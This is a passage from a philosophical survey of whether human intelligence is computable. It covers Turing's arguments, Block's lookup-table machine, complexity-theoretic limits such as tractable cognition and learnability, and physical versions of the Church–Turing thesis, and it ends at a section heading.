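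The example makes imitation look easier than it may be. We know the value of π and roughly how inaccurate an analyser is, so we can write down the probabilities. To imitate a person, a program would need suitable probabilities for every question an interrogator might ask, including what the person thinks of Picasso. Turing gave no argument that these probabilities are computable. A program could do well in the game without computing any particular person's function even approximately, because the interrogator has not met the person and will accept many different answers as human.

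Turing claimed in this passage that the computer could give "the right sort of answer", and that this would be enough for the game. This is weaker than the claim Hodges attributes to him, that a program can approximate the brain as closely as anyone desires.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Another objection starts from the premise that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. We might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn on both lights together. Turing agreed that a complete set of such rules seems impossible. According to the objection, people would be no better than machines if they had such rules, and since they have none, they cannot be machines.

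This argument is a fallacy, because people might be machines that don't use rules of conduct. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can think about and decide to follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature about a person's body. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, and "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour. If people had no complete laws of behaviour, it would follow that they are not machines. But the fact that nobody has written complete rules of conduct is no evidence that people lack complete laws of behaviour.

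Turing had drawn a similar distinction at a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, according to notes that Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Someone doing a sum on a blackboard may consciously work towards the answer while unaware of what their nerve cells are doing. When the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi claimed that a machine is fully specifiable but a mind is not, Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet.

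He supported this reply with a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. At two seconds each, an observer could try fewer than one in 500,000 of the sixteen-digit numbers in a thousand years, which Turing considered a reasonable time for such an investigation.

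The program shows that an observer can fail to find laws that exist, so our failure to find complete laws of human behaviour is weak evidence that there are none. But the program is not evidence that such laws exist. Even if they do, they might not be computable, and Turing noted that something governed by laws of behaviour need not be a discrete-state machine.

### A conjecture

In his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that he believed computers would, in about fifty years, play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He called this a conjecture and defended conjectures as useful guides to research. Near the end of the paper he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. Copeland, introducing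 the paper in a later collection, quotes Gandy's recollection that Turing intended it more as propaganda than as "a penetrating contribution to philosophy".

Turing came closest to a positive argument about the mind when he compared it to an onion. We can explain some operations of the mind mechanically and conclude that they are only an outer skin around the real mind. When we strip that skin off, we find another that we can explain in the same way. If we eventually reach a skin with nothing inside, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing added that the mind would still not be a discrete-state machine, and he described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

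### The conditions for imitating a brain

In 1951 Turing gave a BBC radio talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he set out the argument more carefully than he had in 1950. It has roughly this form:

1. A digital computer can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results, provided that calculation can in principle predict what the machine will do, and that the computer has enough storage and speed.
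2. Real brains are machines of this sort.
3. So a suitably programmed digital computer would behave like a brain.

The first step follows from the universality of digital computers. This universality does not extend to bulldozers, steam engines or telescopes, because their work is not producing answers. Turing thought that the computers of 1951 were probably fast enough to imitate a brain, but that doing so would take at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer.

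The second step is the hardest to justify because it assumes that a person could in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine could then predict it too, so the step assumes that the brain's behaviour is computable. Turing listed this among the assumptions that "can quite reasonably be challenged" rather than deriving it from universality, and he admitted that nobody knew how to do such a calculation.

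Turing also mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things, rules out such a calculation even in theory. The philosopher Proudfoot quotes Eddington's 1928 claim that physics "is no longer pledged to a scheme of deterministic law". Eddington thought that the brain's decisions have no physical cause and that the mind can "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour". Turing had known these ideas since his youth. He borrowed Eddington's book from his school library for nearly three months in all, and he wrote in an early essay that the will can determine what some of the atoms in the brain do.

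Eddington's position combines two doubts. The first is that quantum events happen by chance, so nobody can predict them exactly. This is not much of an obstacle if physics supplies their probabilities, because Turing had described computers with a random element, which can in effect throw dice. Such a computer could respond with the same probabilities as the brain, as in the example of π. The second doubt is that the mind changes these probabilities. If it does, the probabilities from physics would be wrong for brains, and we would need another way to calculate what people are likely to do.

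Turing did not answer Eddington in the talk. He did discuss chance in connection with free will, which a machine must at least appear to have if it is to imitate a brain. He suggested that the machine's behaviour could depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was unnecessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it works. This explains how a machine could seem unpredictable, but it doesn't show that a brain is predictable.

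Turing concluded in the talk that the wisest criticism of the phrase "electronic brain" was that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. He compared the programmer to someone on a desert island trying to write a book about family life on Mars, with too little paper and no idea what to write. He thought someone would eventually find the program, but told his listeners this was only his opinion.

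### Whether Turing left room for uncomputable thinking

Copeland and Hodges disagree about how far Turing meant to leave open the possibility of machines that can do more than his universal machine. In his biography of Turing, Hodges wrote that Turing had discovered a universal machine that could take over the work of any machine. Copeland objected that the universal machine can take over the work of any *Turing machine*, and that in 1939 Turing described imaginary "oracle" machines that can do more. Copeland also suggested that Turing might have welcomed attempts to build machines that exceed the universal machine.

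Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, replied that Turing had written that an oracle "cannot be a machine". Turing used the oracle to study uncomputable problems in logic, and Hodges found no suggestion that anyone might build one. Turing left oracles out of his general classification of machines in 1948 and never mentioned them in his post-war writings on minds. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that he thought of the brain as an oracle machine, but the phrase "any machine" still goes further than anything Turing proved.

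Copeland also cited the 1950 paper. A digital computer with unlimited storage and a random element is a discrete-state machine, but no universal Turing machine can calculate what it will do. Copeland is right that Turing's argument for universality doesn't cover this case, because Turing wrote that a table can describe a discrete-state machine only if it has finitely many states. But Turing put the storage capacity of the brain at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, and expected 10<sup>9</sup> to be enough for the imitation game. As Hodges points out, Turing thought a machine with a fixed, finite store could do what was needed.

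Hodges and Copeland both think the remark about Eddington in Turing's 1951 talk is important. Hodges calls it the only sentence in Turing's work that suggests a physical process might not be reducible to Turing machines, and credits Copeland with drawing attention to it. Hodges treats it as a loophole in Turing's case, and relates it to quantum mechanics rather than to oracles. In 1953 Turing wrote to Gandy about his attempts at a new quantum mechanics, though he admitted that it "won't really work". Hodges guesses that Turing wanted a fully predictable theory, which would have closed the loophole. The evidence for this is thin, because it is mostly letters and a few remarks that Gandy remembered.

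The 1950 paper discusses another possible exception, telepathy. Turing thought the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, a view few scientists would accept today. He wrote that if we accepted such phenomena, one of the first ideas to go would be that our bodies move simply according to the known laws of physics and others like them. He called the argument from telepathy against thinking machines "quite a strong one". His only practical suggestion was to put the players in a telepathy-proof room, which would protect the game but would not make telepathy computable.

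Penrose attributed to Turing the view that all physical action reduces to the action of a Turing machine. Hodges accepts this as a fair account of what Turing assumed in 1950, though he acknowledges that it goes beyond Turing's explicit words. It fits the 1951 talk less well, because there Turing made predictability a condition and named a physicist who rejected it, though he seems to have expected the condition to hold.

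### Whether Turing thought that thinking is computation

Several well-known philosophers and scientists also attribute computationalism to Turing. Jerry Fodor, one of its main defenders, wrote of "Turing's theory that thinking is computation", by which he meant that mental processes operate on symbols in the head according to their structure, much as a logician manipulates formulas. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, thought that Turing may have been the first to see clearly that the "materials of thought are symbols". Searle, who rejects computationalism, traced it to Turing's 1950 paper. Copeland, in his introduction to *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls Turing a leading early exponent of the theory that the brain is in effect a digital computer.

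Mabaquiao denies that Turing's 1936 and 1950 papers support the interpretation that he took thinking to be computation. The 1936 paper explains what computation is. A person who is calculating is thinking, so some thinking is computation, but it does not follow that all thinking is. The 1950 paper asks when we may attribute intelligence to a machine, and leaves open what intelligence consists of. Turing's test judges a machine by its replies, regardless of the process that produces them. A differential analyser, which is an analog machine, could in principle pass the test too, so passing it cannot show that intelligence is computational.

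This is a good account of those two papers, but Turing wrote more about the brain elsewhere. In 1947 he called the human brain a "digital computing machine", and his 1948 remarks about the infant cortex concern the process in the brain as well as its results. Yet in 1950 he denied that the nervous system is a discrete-state machine. The 1948 report partly reconciles these statements, because in it he classed the brain as a continuous machine but thought we could probably treat it as a discrete one. This comes close to saying that the brain computes, but he never developed it into a theory of how people reason or understand language.

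The evidence for attributing Fodor's version to Turing is much weaker. The nearest passage in the 1950 paper describes a machine with a built-in system of logic. Its store would contain sentences labelled as established facts, conjectures, or statements by an authority. If the machine had stored both "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it would infer the command and start its homework. But Turing offered this as one possible design for a machine that learns, alongside making the machine as simple as possible, and did not claim that children's minds work this way.

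### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) goes further than Mabaquiao and argues that Turing's view of intelligence is incompatible with computationalism. Proudfoot starts from the last section of Turing's 1948 report, headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are not tempted to think an object intelligent if we can predict what it will do, but someone who has not discovered its rules may be.

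Turing then described an experiment and said he had carried out a version of it. A weak chess player sits in one room and plays against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person following a written chess program by hand. The first player may find it hard to tell which opponent is in the other room. Proudfoot treats this as the first version of the imitation game, and emphasizes that it examines how the human player *responds*.

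Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how people would respond to that thing. On a response-dependent account of colour, an object is red if it looks red to normal people under normal conditions. Proudfoot attributes a similar account of thinking to Turing. A machine thinks if, in an actual, unrestricted game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. (The word "actual" is there to exclude imaginary machines that look up every reply in an impossibly large table.)

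The argument against computationalism is as follows:

1. Whether something thinks depends partly on how people would respond to it.
2. So no process inside it is enough, on its own, to make it think.
3. According to computationalism, the right kind of computation inside something is enough to make it think.
4. So computationalism is false.

The third step comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "minimal" computationalism is meant to include as many versions of the view as possible. Proudfoot applies the same reasoning to free will, which on this interpretation depends on whether a machine's teacher finds its behaviour original. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, "the brain is computational, but not the mind".

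It is doubtful that Turing accepted the first step. The sentence from 1948 is about what we *regard* as intelligent. Our training also affects whether we regard a bridge as safe, but not whether it is safe. Proudfoot also relies on Turing's remark in a 1952 radio discussion that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work". But the interrogator in the game must not be an expert on machines and cannot see how they work, so people who have seen the causes are not the ones whose responses count.

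Proudfoot's argument also has a logical gap. Proudfoot acknowledges that Turing gave only a sufficient condition for thinking, namely that a machine thinks if it appears intelligent in the game. Something else, such as the right kind of computation, might also be sufficient. To reach the second step, Proudfoot needs the stronger claim that nothing can think unless people would respond to it in the right way. Turing seems to have rejected such a requirement, because he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine would fail the game.

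Suppose the first step is true anyway. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red in daylight. Similarly, something could think without anyone observing it, as long as an interrogator would respond to it appropriately. Now take a machine that carries out the same computations as a human thinker, at the same speed, and sends the same typed replies. An average interrogator would respond to it just as they would to the person, so if the person thinks, the machine does too. A machine with the right computations would therefore think in every case, but the computations would not be what makes it count as thinking, just as a tomato's surface does not make it red without some reference to how people see.

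Proudfoot's argument is therefore mainly about what the word "thinking" means. A computationalist could accept all of it and restate the theory as a claim about the process in people's heads that leads them to give intelligent answers. How observers respond to those answers doesn't settle whether that process is a computation. Proudfoot's objection also doesn't affect Chalmers's second claim, that computation explains cognitive processes and behaviour, or the computability claim, which is about what people do in response to what they take in, whether or not anyone would call it thinking.

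## Finite lives, lookup tables and limits of time and memory

Whether the computability claim is true depends partly on which functions we count as the functions of human intelligence. If we count only one person's responses to what they take in during one life, the claim is true, because every function with finitely many inputs is computable, whether or not it has anything to do with minds.

### Functions with finitely many inputs

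Suppose a function pairs 1 with 40, 2 with 7 and 3 with 40, and has no other inputs. No rule connects these numbers, but a Turing machine can compute the function because its table can have a separate state for each input, with instructions for writing the matching output. A function with a trillion inputs needs a much larger table, but the method is the same. For a similar reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, every number with finitely many digits is computable.

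This is true even when nobody knows the outputs. No Turing machine computes the whole halting function, but some machine computes the part that covers only programs of up to a thousand symbols, each starting on a blank tape. There are finitely many such programs, so a machine can do this by storing the correct list of which ones halt and which run forever. We might never know which machine has the correct list, but a function is computable as long as some machine computes it.

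A person's actual life is one history of inputs and one history of responses, so a lookup table with a single entry covers it. A more interesting function also includes what the person would have done given other inputs. This function is finite too if there is a limit to how long the person could live and only finitely many differences between inputs at any moment affect what the person does.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the second condition probably holds. He imagines a covering over all your sense organs that rounds every stimulus to a fixed number of decimal places. If the rounding is fine enough, he thinks, it would make no difference to your brain or behaviour, because no physical system can amplify infinitely small differences. This is a better reason than Webb's for saying that people distinguish finitely many states of the environment,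 since it does not depend on what a calculating clerk might confuse. However, the argument rests on a claim about physics, and Block admits he does not know enough physics to pursue it.

If chance affects the responses, the table has to list probabilities. Some of these might be uncomputable, but the table can round them to fifty decimal places, and nobody could detect the difference by observing one life.

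Under these assumptions, the computability claim is trivially true of any mortal creature. It would be true even of someone whose brain contained a device for computing the halting function, because the device could answer only finitely many questions in that person's lifetime.

### Ignoring death and limited memory

The claim has more content if we ignore some of the limits on what people actually do. Logicians do this when they say that a person could "in principle" finish a truth-table test that would take longer than a lifetime. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguished competence, what a person's knowledge of a language makes possible, from performance, what the person does with it. Chomsky holds that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, but that boredom, distraction, limited memory and death prevent us from using it fully.

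The performance of someone who has learned long multiplication consists of a few thousand answers, some of them wrong. Their competence is the ability to multiply any two whole numbers. No finite table can list all the products, so it is significant that a finite set of rules can produce them.

Suppose a person lives forever but has a finite memory. If there are finitely many possible internal states and inputs, and together they determine what the person does next, a finite table still describes the whole life, as it described Turing's clicking wheel. Unlimited time alone therefore adds very little. The claim that human behavior is computable becomes substantial if memory can also grow without limit, because the person could then meet infinitely many situations, which no finite table can cover.

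One justification for ignoring limits on memory is that they seem separate from the skill. People who cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads can do it on paper, using steps they already know. The paper extends what they can do without teaching them anything new about multiplication, and it is reasonable to infer that more paper would extend it further.

This justification relies on facts about what happens inside people. Block points out that memory might be so bound up with how we process language that it makes no sense to talk of adding unlimited memory and leaving the rest unchanged. A person's behaviour cannot settle which function to attribute to them either. Suppose someone has correctly multiplied every pair of numbers they have ever tried, none longer than twenty digits. Their answers fit ordinary multiplication, which is computable, but they also fit an uncomputable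 function that agrees with multiplication up to twenty digits and depends on the halting function after that. We prefer ordinary multiplication because we think we know roughly how the person multiplies.

The computability claim concerns results, but deciding which results an idealised person would produce requires assumptions about the process. Gödel's objection to Turing shows how much can depend on those assumptions. Giving a mathematician unlimited paper but fixed concepts excludes the development that Gödel thought might go beyond any machine. If the concepts can instead develop forever, deciding the results requires knowing how they would develop, which nobody knows.

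### Newman's chess program

The BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) raised the possibility of replacing thought by brute force. Max Newman, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, complained that too much of the argument was about hypothetical machines and ignored how long they would take. He said it would take only an hour or so to write a program for the Manchester computer that found the best chess move by analysing every possible continuation, "if you didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years".

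Turing agreed that time was the source of "all the real technical difficulty", but thought the difficulties might not be as bad as they seemed, because brains manage such things in a reasonable time. The brain's speed is good evidence that some physical system can do the work quickly, but weaker evidence that a digital computer can, since the brain might work in a way that a computer could imitate only very slowly.

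Proudfoot interprets this exchange as an early discussion of the objection that a machine could pass Turing's test by looking up its replies in a huge table. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* likewise presents it as an answer to that objection. Newman's example differs slightly because his program stores no replies and works out each move by searching. A search uses far less memory than a table but takes far more time. Either method can compute the right function without doing anything we would be inclined to call thinking.

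### Block's table

Block's 1981 article contains the best-known version of the table, though the computer scientist John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in 1956. Block notes that there are finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further reply from the interrogator, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

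Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it is not intelligent, the view is false. The table and Aunt Bertha could compute the same function by very different processes, as in the sorting example. Block's case raises the possibility that this difference in process determines whether there is any thinking at all.

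How big would the table be? An interrogator who types 50 words a minute types 3,000 words in an hour. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000<sup>3,000</sup> possible sequences, which is 10<sup>12,000</sup>. Most are gibberish, but other ways of counting also give enormous numbers:

| Assumption | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| 3,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10<sup>12,000</sup> |
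| 3,000 words of Basic English, which has 850 words | about 10<sup>8,800</sup> |
| 3,000 words of predictable English, at 5 bits (32 likely choices) per word | about 10<sup>4,500</sup> |
| Block's estimate: 100 sentences, each chosen from 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful ones | 10<sup>1,500</sup> |

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimated that a single remark of up to 85 words could take 10<sup>367</sup> forms. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even the table for one reply would not fit in it.

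In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation a lookup table could support. Shieber assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, and so the size of the table. If the whole universe were memory, with one bit in every cube about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, it could hold about 2<sup>610</sup> bits. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives a conversation of about 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add only about 0.6 seconds. Because signals from distant parts of the memory would take too long to arrive, the real limit is about 27 seconds.

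Block had several answers to the objection about size. The view he was attacking is about what intelligence is, so he thought a merely possible counterexample was enough to refute it. He also suggested that if matter is infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside something the size of a human head. Proudfoot reports that by 1995 Block accepted that the machine was "only logically possible, not physically possible".

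Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle. But he argues that, assuming only that a machine has to fit in the universe, performing well in a long enough conversation is overwhelming evidence that it is not using a table. Computer scientists accept similar evidence in interactive proofs, where the chance of answering by luck becomes tiny over a series of unpredictable questions. Shieber concludes that Block's table gives us no practical reason to doubt that a machine that passes is intelligent, though he does not claim that every such machine is.

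The table is also far larger than anything we have come across, which is a reason to distrust our intuition that it is like a toaster. McDermott adds that its contents need not come from a team of writers. If a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, another program could work out all its replies in advance and store them. McDermott thinks we should then attribute to the table whatever mental states we would attribute to the original program. This doesn't follow, because working out answers in advance can remove the process that made the original intelligent. A child who reads 7 × 8 = 56 from a printed table is not multiplying, even if a program multiplied the numbers to produce the table.

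Neither reply affects the more modest point that the right function does not guarantee the right process. Block also described a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and so types whatever you would type. This example avoids the problem of size, because the computer would solve the same equations repeatedly and its memory would not need to double with every few words. Block thought that it would not be intelligent either, but this is much less obvious than it is for the table. Shieber reports that Block later said he went too far in a closely related claim about a robot that works from a theory of a person's psychology.

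### Tractable cognition

If almost any behaviour is computable with a large enough table, it is more informative to claim that the functions of human intelligence are computable with the time and memory people have. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence consists largely in avoiding searches that grow exponentially. Block replied that human beings may only postpone this growth for long enough to get by, but even that would limit which processes people could be using.

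Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Suppose a detective has 60 yes-or-no questions and a list of clues, each connecting three of them, such as "Ann lied, or Ben was home, or the clock was slow". Deciding whether any set of answers satisfies all the clues is a problem logicians call 3-SAT. Checking one set of answers is quick, but there are 2<sup>60</sup> sets, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years to try them all. Each additional question doubles that time.

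Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, and that NP-hard problems are therefore intractable.

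The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij used these ideas in 2008 to defend the tractable cognition thesis, the claim that the functions that make up human cognition must be tractable. In many psychological theories, people find the most probable explanation of what they see, or the most coherent set of beliefs. These problems are often NP-hard, so the theories conflict with the thesis. Van Rooij thinks polynomial time is too strict a requirement. An exponential algorithm may be fast enough if the exponential part depends only on something that stays small. If only 10 of our detective's 1,000 questions are still in doubt, there are just 1,024 combinations to check.

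Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2018) examined a defence that psychologists might offer, that people only behave as if they computed the intractable function while using a shortcut that gives nearly the same results. But getting close to the right answer is often NP-hard too, in which case no fast shortcut can reliably do it.

Intractability results are therefore useful against theories that are too strong, but they don't show that people do anything impossible. If P and NP differ, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard problem for all inputs, but the inputs people meet may be easy. For example, if every clue connects only two questions, the detective's problem is in P. People may also get the hard cases wrong. The thesis further assumes that the brain has no physical shortcut that would be extremely slow to simulate, but it doesn't require thinking to be computation.

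In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth deserves as much philosophical attention as the difference between computable and uncomputable functions. One of his examples is the lookup table, which could in principle handle any conversation of limited length. Anyone who says that no computer could converse as people do must therefore mean that no computer of reasonable size could. That claim is much harder to establish, because it has to rule out every clever program, not just tables. Aaronson's argument is convincing, but complexity theory describes growth over unlimited inputs. It does not strictly determine how long a problem of a fixed size will take, so the idealisation that gave the computability claim its content is needed here as well.

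### Learning human behaviour from examples

A function could be easy to compute even though nobody could feasibly find a program for it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* that something like this is true of human cognition, and claim to have proved that building a system with human-like cognition from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can freely sample pairs of situations and human behaviours. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that produces suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, her program has to succeed slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

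The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive pairs of an input and a label of 0 or 1, and are promised that either some short, fast program always predicts the label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this problem is intractable if NP-hard problems are. If Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any data, we could give it the pairs and test the program it found. A program that beat chance would show that the first possibility was true, and failure would indicate the second. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such method exists.

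Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this proof does not establish the claim about human behaviour. The proof needs a method that works on *every* source of data that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Ingenia needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which was already well known, and cryptographers design such functions deliberately.

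Guerzhoy supports this by pointing out that the proof uses no facts about human beings. If we replaced "human behaviour" throughout with "telling dark images from light ones", the same reasoning would show that a computer cannot feasibly learn to do that, which is false.

One might repair the proof by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes examples of every computable function, even unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They would need paper, and if the data included what they wrote on it, the learning problem might become much easier. Without that writing, the problem might be hard but uninteresting, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

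The paper also describes its result as a lower bound, since Ingenia's situation is simpler than a real engineer's. But Ingenia's problem is harder in another way, because learning from arbitrary data is harder than learning from human data. Guerzhoy's objection shows that the proof fails, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour is learnable. Programs trained on human writing already choose suitable replies far more often than chance, which suggests that much of human behaviour is not among the hard cases.

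Even a sound version of the theorem would show only that a program for human behaviour is hard to find from examples. Such a program could still exist, so the theorem would not affect the computability claim.

### What the intractability results assume

All these intractability results are conditional, because nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Even if someone did, the problems might not require exponential time, because some running times grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential.

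Suppose an algorithm takes 2<sup>√n</sup> steps for *n* questions. For 400 questions that is about a million steps, while checking every combination takes about 10<sup>120</sup>. So even if P and NP differ, the fact that a psychological theory is NP-hard does not imply that people would need exponential time to do what it describes.

Arguments that a problem is intractable even by van Rooij's more permissive standard need a further assumption, often the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which nobody has proved either.

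The 2024 theorem depends on the assumption that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, solves NP-hard problems. If P equals NP, this assumption is false, and a computer could quickly find a short, fast program that fits a given set of examples whenever one exists. Whether P equals NP is an open question.

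## Whether physics makes the brain's functions computable

A lookup table could match one person's behaviour for one lifetime, but only because lifetimes are finite. Physics may offer a more interesting reason to accept the computability claim. If the laws of nature are computable, one program containing those laws and a description of a brain could work out how that brain would respond to any input, however long its owner lived. The argument goes as follows:

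1. The brain is a physical system.
2. Whatever a physical system does is computable.
3. So the functions that the brain carries out are computable.

Most of the dispute is about whether everything physical is computable. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain is physical and some of what it does is uncomputable. Some people believe in a non-physical mind and deny that the brain's physics settles what a person does.

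Defenders of the argument often call its second premise the physical Church–Turing thesis, a name that covers several claims. Piccinini distinguishes a modest one from a bold one.

### The modest thesis

The modest thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical *computer* can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) sets six conditions on physical computation, all meant to ensure that people could use the process to find things out. They must be able to read the inputs and outputs without error, choose the input, and repeat the process. Someone must be able to state a rule connecting outputs to inputs without mentioning the process. The device must be physically possible to build and must not break down before it finishes.

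The evidence for the modest thesis is good, since every computer anyone has built computes only computable functions. Piccinini adds that neural mechanisms are small and probably cannot access the exotic regions of space and time that some designs for more powerful machines rely on.

But the modest thesis doesn't settle whether the solar system, the weather or the brain is a computer. To apply it to the brain, we need the premise that the brain computes, which is a large part of what computationalists are trying to establish. Given that premise, the thesis implies only that a Turing machine can compute any function the brain computes.

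Even if the premise is true, the modest thesis may cover little of what people do. Mental arithmetic meets the conditions fairly well, but conversation does not, because no independent rule specifies the right reply, and a person who hears the same question twice is in a different state the second time.

The bold thesis is that whatever any physical system does is computable, whether or not the system is a computer. If true, it would directly support the computability claim, so the argument from physics depends on it. Ord (2002), in *Hypercomputation*, describes one way the modest thesis could be true and the bold one false. The universe might contain uncomputable processes that nobody can harness.

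### Gandy's conditions on machines

Gandy tried to derive a claim of this kind from general physical assumptions. Turing's clerk changes one symbol at a time, while billions of neurons work simultaneously in a brain, so Gandy wanted an analysis that covered machines with many parts acting at once. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, explain the four conditions that he set in 1980 on a "discrete deterministic mechanical device":

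1. The device has a set of possible states, and a fixed rule takes each state to the next.
2. Its parts may consist of smaller parts, and those of smaller parts again, but there is a limit to how complex this structure can be.
3. Its basic parts come in a limited number of types.
4. What happens to each part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood.

The last condition, local causation, rests on the physical assumptions that the device's parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. If each step takes a billionth of a second, light travels about 30 centimetres per step, so only parts within that distance can affect a given part during one step. If no part is smaller than a cubic millimetre, at most roughly a hundred million parts fit within that distance.

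Gandy proved that any function such a device computes is computable. His proof covers difficult cases in which many parts act on the same region at once, but the idea is easier to see in a simple example. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. For example, if a cell is on and fewer than two of its neighbours are on, it goes off at the next step. All the cells change together, but a Turing machine can go through the old grid one cell at a time and write the new grid on another part of its tape.

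Turing justified his limits by appealing to human memory. Gandy appealed to physics instead, as Sieg and Byrnes explain in *An abstract model for parallel computations*. Gandy's argument therefore avoids the objection that daydreaming people do not need to keep their states of mind distinct.

Gandy also believed that every discrete deterministic device meets his four conditions, but Copeland and Shagrir disagree. Gandy admitted that local causation fails in Newton's physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. Copeland and Shagrir imagine two machines that share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If their relative timing happened to follow the halting function, the sequence on the tape would be uncomputable, although each machine alone would be ordinary. Nobody has evidence that time behaves like this, but the example shows that Gandy's conclusion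 depends on the laws of nature.

Brains probably satisfy local causation, since nerve signals travel far more slowly than light. But Gandy's theorem covers only discrete, deterministic devices, and he excluded "essentially analogue" ones. Neuroscientists usually describe a neuron's voltage as varying continuously, and chance may affect when the neuron fires.

### Continuous quantities and approximate simulation

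In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine could *perfectly* simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. He recognized that no Turing machine could do this if physical quantities are continuous. A voltage that can take any value in a range has more possible values than there are Turing machines, so almost all of these values are uncomputable, meaning that no Turing machine can print their digits one after another.

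This refutes the bold thesis if that thesis requires exact simulation, but the failure has little to do with brains in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a revised version called the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who published a similar claim in the same year. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy, such as each voltage to within a thousandth or a millionth of a millivolt. We must be able to choose the accuracy, because the thesis would be trivial if any approximation counted, however rough.

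Approximating the brain's physics may not be enough to compute a person's responses, because responses are often discrete, such as saying yes or no. Suppose someone says yes exactly when a certain voltage is above a threshold. A machine that calculates the voltage more and more accurately will eventually determine which side of the threshold it is on, unless the voltage is exactly at the threshold, in which case the machine will never finish. Random noise in the brain would remove this difficulty. The probability of saying yes would then rise gradually as the voltage passed the threshold, and a machine could approximate that probability at every voltage, including the threshold.

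### Pour-El and Richards's wave

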